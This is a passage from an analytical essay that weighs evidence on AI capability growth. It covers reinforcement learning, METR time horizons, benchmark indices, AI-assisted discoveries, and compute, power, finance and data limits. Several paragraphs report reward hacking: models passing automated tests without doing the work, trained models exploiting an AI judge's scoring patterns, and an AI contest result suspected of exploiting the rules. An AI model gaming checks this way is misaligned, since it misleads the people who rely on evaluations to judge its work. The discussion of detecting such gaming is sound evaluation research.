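Two other studies connect this training to the older scaling laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and settings follow power laws in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess experiments to show that a model's performance after reinforcement learning could be predicted from its pretraining loss, so diminishing returns in pretraining carried over. If language models behave the same way, reinforcement learning builds on pretraining, but laboratories still have to pay for that pretraining.

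### New ability or better aim

Critics doubt that this training adds any ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version.

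A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in one out of a hundred. After training, it solves A 95 per cent of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, both models would almost certainly solve A, while the base model would also have a 92 per cent chance of solving B and the trained model would have none.

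Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare successes to rule out lucky guesses. In one problem set, they found a valid derivation in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved. They concluded that training had made the model better at picking reasoning it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve. But distillation is little help to a frontier laboratory, which has no stronger model to use.

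Even if they are right, the limit they found is what the base model can already do, not human ability. Their result revives the imitation objection only if pretraining cannot take a model beyond human level.

Liu and colleagues got a different result in *ProRL* (2025). According to Khatri and colleagues, *ProRL* trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and the model found strategies that its base model lacked. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds that the model's range kept growing on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

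Later work explains part of the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), models learned to solve some problems that had been beyond the base model, but too much practice on easier problems lowered the overall pass@256. An average can therefore hide new abilities when others are lost. Cheng and colleagues usually saw the pattern that Yue's team had reported. But on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have found it.

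How much of this counts as new ability depends on the definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability and would eventually produce any proof by chance. In practice, an ability counts as new if the base model does not show it within some feasible number of attempts.

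On long tasks the distinction between reliability and ability fades anyway, because small gains in accuracy at each step multiply, as they do over the digits of a long sum. In a 50-step proof, raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from about one in 70,000 attempts to about one in 13. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this multiplication to explain how a model that practises on problems it can solve becomes able to solve ones it previously couldn't, producing new proofs from steps it could already perform.

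Reliability also matters more where there is no checker. A mathematician can run the base model a thousand times and keep whatever passes a checker, but without one she has no way to choose among the answers. So for premise 4, a model that is only more reliable could still be a large advance. Most of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than a frontier laboratory could do, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how far it can go.

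### Longer reasoning and its cost

Reinforcement learning also trains models to make use of more time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Each extra step uses inference compute, which adds to the cost every time the model does the task.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that much of the recent progress came from this longer reasoning and will be expensive to continue. He relies on graphs OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 by training would take 10,000 times the compute.

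Companies could afford such increases because they had started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1 per cent more to train than the models they were built on. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, however, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. He guesses that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase, which is not feasible. Still, according to an answer in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, there should be room for about a tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matches pretraining, and another tenfold after that. In Ord's view, long-run gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which gives a model more time but does not make it more intelligent.

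Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both halves of this. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as smaller models learn to match larger ones and reasoning becomes more concise. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because it consists of slopes estimated from a few data points for early models. Better algorithms can change such slopes, and the recipe of Khatri and colleagues more than doubled one, though at much smaller scale.

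Ord's figure is best treated as a description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025. His point about cost still holds for new abilities, because the falling prices that Epoch reports are for abilities that already exist. Recursive self-improvement would rely on the newest models, which cost the most when they first become useful for research. If each copy of an artificial researcher needs a lot of inference compute, a laboratory must either run fewer copies or take chips away from experiments.

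Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes a fairer measure, the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If an AI costs $50 on a task that would cost $500 with a human, and later $500 on a task that would cost $5,000, its cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 10% of the human cost, so it is no less competitive with people.

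### Work without a quick verdict

Research also requires judgements that no program can grade, such as which direction to pursue. For premise 4 to hold, a model must therefore either transfer its skill from checkable tasks or learn from a less reliable judge.

The evidence for transfer is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training helped it with code but not with everything else. Their explanation is that training makes certain strategies more common across all tasks, which helps with a new task if those strategies suit it and hurts if they crowd out the ones it needs. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reasoning learned from checkable tasks helps much less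 with general questions than with other checkable tasks.

A laboratory could use another AI model as the judge, but the trained model may then learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly instead of answers that are true. According to the survey, as the reward becomes less independent of the model being trained, measured gains depend more on patterns in the reward that the model can exploit.

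Using real research results as the reward would avoid that problem but require an enormous amount of computing. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, which involved about 1.6 million attempts, and a program could mark each one almost immediately. If every attempt were instead a proposal for a training experiment, and each experiment took 16,000 GPU-hours like the longer trials of Khatri and colleagues, marking them all would occupy 200,000 chips for about 15 years. Smaller experiments need less computing but can reward the wrong choice. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with a small amount of compute fell behind with a large amount. Fitting a curve to the early part of each run can catch some of these reversals, provided the rest of the run follows the curve.

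## Scores of released models against human experts

Comparing the scores of released models and people is a more direct test of premise 3 than small training experiments are, but the result depends heavily on which people are chosen. A model might outdo the average person, a qualified professional, the best living specialist or a whole team, and premise 3 concerns at least the best specialist.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

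Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by rating tasks according to how long people need to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

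METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which amounts to

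*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

METR (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. In March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The first four rows of the table give the January values, and the last three give corrected values from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Before the correction, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours.

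| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
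| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates it grows about 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting date chosen. It also depends on the tasks. The previous set of 170 tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend even though the models had not changed.

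In May 2026, when METR published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its margin of error runs to 60 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," according to Understanding AI.

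On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls predicting in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The tasks have changed since her forecast, so the comparison is loose.

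### What a one-week horizon means

The professionals METR hires have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says that someone who already knew the project would be faster. A one-week horizon therefore means that a model completes about half of the tasks that would take a capable newcomer a week. METR hasn't compared the models with the best engineer in each speciality. And because METR times only the people who succeed, the horizon doesn't show whether a model fails more or less often than the professionals do.

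The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected early on both to using human time as a measure of difficulty and to the 50 per cent bar (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent, which show very similar trends but are much shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the headline figure. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives about 20 seconds, but this is too unreliable to treat as a measurement, because METR has too few short tasks to check it and a handful of broken ones would distort it. Still, someone who needs work to be right the first time should expect much less than the headline figure suggests. The 50 per cent figure is more useful where a checker can discard the failures.

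The latest gains were also uneven. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks must be scorable by a program, never involve dealing with other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. To test whether the trend is limited to software, METR examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The data were less robust, but they showed similar exponential growth from very different starting points. This answers the objection that only programming is improving, but it doesn't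 show how to convert a one-week horizon in software into a figure for law or biology.

Automatic scoring also makes the models look better than they are, because a software patch can fix a bug and still be unsuitable for the rest of the project. METR reported in March that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real software.

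Models can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for suspicious attempts, and several people review the results before the final scoring. In a January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error or the task was easy to cheat on. Leaks are less of a worry than with published exams because METR keeps most tasks private, as Marcus acknowledges, but a company can still train its models on work of the same general kind.

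Figures from inside the laboratories suggest that AI agents have much shorter time horizons on real work than in extrapolations from public benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Their 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore a few hours at most on this work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizon at 80 per cent success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible or ambiguous requests. The benchmark extrapolations are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

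Part of that gap comes from the units. Naam notes that an insider may need a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need, so a week on METR's scale could be half a day on OpenAI's. That leaves a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could explain. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The evidence for this is weaker, because researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold the success rate down.

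### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes in a much wider range of tests. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

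where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* its slope. If ability equals difficulty, the model should score 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving two reference models set scores.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. Its more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. In November, OpenAI put the pace at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

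These rates agree well with METR's. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This agreement gives only limited support to the rates, because both measures rely mostly on questions that a program can mark and could miss the same weaknesses.

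Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models appeared to be the cause. A new training method can speed up progress once without causing continued acceleration, so this result supports premise 1 more than premise 5. METR's study of Anthropic's models relies on internal data instead. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

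Any statement about speed has a deeper problem, because nobody has shown that five points on the index are the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 160, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A small gain on a benchmark can be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. With scientific breakthroughs, for instance, the first few per cent of successes matter far more than the rest. Benchmarks may therefore be able to rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

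If Lewis is right, "AI is improving twice as fast" has no clear meaning unless it refers to a particular measure. His argument affects Premise 3 less, because we need only a ranking to say that a machine has passed the best human. But the index ranks models against one another and has no fixed level for the best human.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems can be used to compare a model with the world's best mathematicians without recruiting them for an exam, because a model that solves a problem specialists have tried for decades to solve has done something they had not.

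METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anybody credited AI. AI agents gathered and analysed the data. The two METR researchers in charge audited the work but warn that mistakes probably remain.

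In mathematics, METR considered five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so nobody could choose the problems to suit the AI. By August 2026, people working with AI had resolved three entries that year. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. The conjecture holds that a polynomial function can always be undone by another polynomial function if its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the function stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from a list of 100 by Ben Green, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of another by constructing a group, a type of algebraic object, that finite permutations cannot approximate.

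Confidence in these results depends partly on how easy they are to check. Algebra software can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Checking a long proof takes specialists much more effort. When METR wrote, Green had not yet marked either of the problems on his list as solved.

METR calls these results weak evidence that mathematics is progressing faster. Mathematicians resolved 13 entries on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, so two or three in 2026 could be chance. The much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise, with many solutions attributed to AI. However, METR had to guess the solution dates from the years of the cited papers, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR cannot explain. The monthly number of new combinatorics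 papers nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers need not mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined preprints up to June and found that errors in mathematical theorems had not declined since 2022 and that the number of results per paper had not increased.

Computer security shows the sharpest change. The developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, at least 18 of them found by AI. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Anyone can inspect the code of both programs, so many experts had missed these flaws. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. Companies have also spent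 heavily on the search, so the rise reflects their spending as well as AI's ability.

On algorithms, by contrast, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proven bound on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. Two of the seven are contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible, and these are the most relevant to premise 5. In one, which uses a small language model, AI made five contributions that account for little of the overall gain. In the other, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23 per cent, which is not outstanding by past standards. An even faster AI result is not officially recognised, and METR notes concerns that it exploits the rules.

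METR finds this puzzling, given how many individual successes researchers have announced. One possible explanation is secrecy, since a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to share it. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, helps with developing frontier models. Public records could therefore miss an acceleration that is already under way.

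Solving a famous problem is weaker evidence that a model surpasses the best humans than it seems. Most doctoral students in mathematics prove something new, but few are among the best mathematicians. A model can also attempt thousands of problems while the public hears only of the successes. Suppose it cheaply solves one open problem in a thousand, while a specialist would solve one in ten after a year's work on each. The model could make more discoveries than a whole department and still be less likely than the specialist to solve any given problem. The result may also depend on human skill that is hard to see. METR points out that a generic prompt can conceal the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

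### Tasks that need an expert's judgement

The November update to METR's measurements included tasks in which people judge the quality of the work. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's own job. Its employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

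The employees were judging work in their own speciality, so the models faced a much harder standard than the speed of a contractor new to the project. This standard is also closer to what premise 4 requires, because designing an informative test is a large part of research. A few tasks at one organisation can't show how far behind the models are or how long they will stay behind. But they count heavily against the claim that current models are better than experts at everything, since one clear exception is enough to refute it. No number of high scores on checkable tasks can establish that claim, because such tasks leave out the work in which exceptions are most likely.

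## Chips, power, money and data for further scaling

Premise 2, that the inputs to AI can keep growing, depends on supply. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That record is more than a year old, but this may only be because companies have stopped disclosing their figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having little data on closed models after early 2025. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party page that draws on Epoch AI's database, has no frontier model released by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026 at the top of its list. Outsiders therefore don't know whether training compute is still growing fivefold a year.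 They can only estimate what the companies could have trained with their chips and data centers.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute

OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each full generation of GPT than for the last. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. *Power & grid demand* estimates that GPT-5 used far less, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^26. Some commentators concluded that scaling was dead.

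Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) has a better explanation. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, all the training that follows. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In a rough example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than it could spare while Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

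The final training run accounts for only part of a lab's compute spending. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on all research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. So GPT-5 shows that OpenAI had found a better use for additional money than a larger pretraining run, not that larger runs had stopped helping. It also shows that the fivefold trend describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Much of the progress in those years must have come from better methods and data and from longer reasoning, so a slowdown in training compute might slow capability gains by less than the scaling curves suggest.

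Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but no figure for its training compute has been published, so nobody can check the prediction.

### A forecast from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. The answer was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The study considered each constraint separately:

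| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model's layers. A larger model needs more sequential steps, so at some size a training run can't finish in a reasonable time no matter how many chips it uses. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

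The target is 400 times Grok 4's training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach the target in ln 400 / ln 5, or about 3.7 years, in early 2029. Fourfold growth would take 4.3 years, and threefold growth would take 5.5 years, reaching the target at the very end of 2030. The forecast could therefore still hold if growth slowed from fivefold to threefold a year. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also describes continued growth to 2030 as feasible. The main reasons it gives for why growth might slow are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

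### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated the power such a run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that was 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But by 2030 chips might be four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic might double that efficiency, and the run might last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All data centres in the United States consumed about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

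Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The 2024 study projected that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, so New Carlisle reached the low end of that range about four years early. But the largest site that Epoch AI knows to be under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have only about 2,263 megawatts when it is finished in 2028. A 6-gigawatt training run in 2029 would have to be spread over several sites unless somebody starts building a much larger one soon. There is still time to do so, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives 1 to 3.6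 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt.

Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every 10 months (2.3-fold growth a year) and the record for computing capacity every 7 months (3.3-fold). Colossus 2 holds the computing record, and Epoch AI projected that by July 2026 it would match 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A 100-day training run at 40 per cent of the chips' combined speed would total 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, between seven and eight times Grok 4's training compute. On the trend of fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach eight or nine times Grok 4's by November 2026. One existing site could therefore do a training run roughly on trend if its owner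 used all its chips for that run.

### Chips and memory

Under the same 40 per cent assumption, a 300-day run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 19 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But if the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will exceed 300 million by the end of 2028, and the run would need about 6 per cent of it.

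That growth rate is realistic for now. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20 per cent share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute couldn't grow much faster than chip production. To keep up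 fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

AI chips also need memory that can supply data quickly enough. This high-bandwidth memory makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model running at once. The 50 million copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses" are within that range, so memory supply does not rule out that number.

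Most of those copies would be working for customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for the text that models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and by May 2026 the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year. Training runs and research experiments compete with paying customers for the same machines.

### Who pays for it

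Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, slightly less than the cost of six such centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, the four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion.

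Their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for this. The largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow only 23 per cent, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On that trend, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over, according to Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, too little to offset the others' shortfall.

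Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Revenue at that level would cover a compute bill of $40 billion a year and could help pay for the next round of chips, though it might not also cover salaries and other costs.

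Other companies' borrowing also funds much of Anthropic's expansion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of this debt. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys over a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion don't have Broadcom's protection and are repaid last, so they receive 8.5 per cent interest, while most of the protected lenders receive 5.75 per cent.

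Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on scaling. That seems right for 2026, since investors agreed to lend much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the lenders are less protected than they appear. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic would struggle to pay at the same time as the used chips lost value and Broadcom's sales fell.

Delivery looks like the tighter limit for now. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the expected $50 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Investors in those suppliers also worried that rising interest rates would make borrowing too expensive.

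### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with all the compute going to pretraining, would need a model of 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the stock. The study of scaling to 2030 avoided this problem by counting images, audio and video and allowing models to see the same data more than once. It estimated the available data at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, by far the widest range for any supply it considered.

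Developers can also make data. A model can write mathematics problems with solutions, and a program can keep only the correct ones, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Developers also build environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated settings a little like video games. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, more than they used to, and some guesses put generating data internally at about 20 per cent of their compute. How far developers can make up for the shortage of human text therefore depends partly on their money and chips.

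People still have to design the tasks that models train on. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds environments for several frontier companies, told Transformer that environments for resisting attacks on models require expert attackers, and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also said that developers "just produce slop" when they try to build environments too quickly.

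This scarcity could slow self-improvement as well as ordinary scaling. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that AI research consists of many skills learned on the job, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and talked through the work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt at training on them would fail. He thinks such delays could add up to several years. METR, which looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic, takes the opposite view for the short term.

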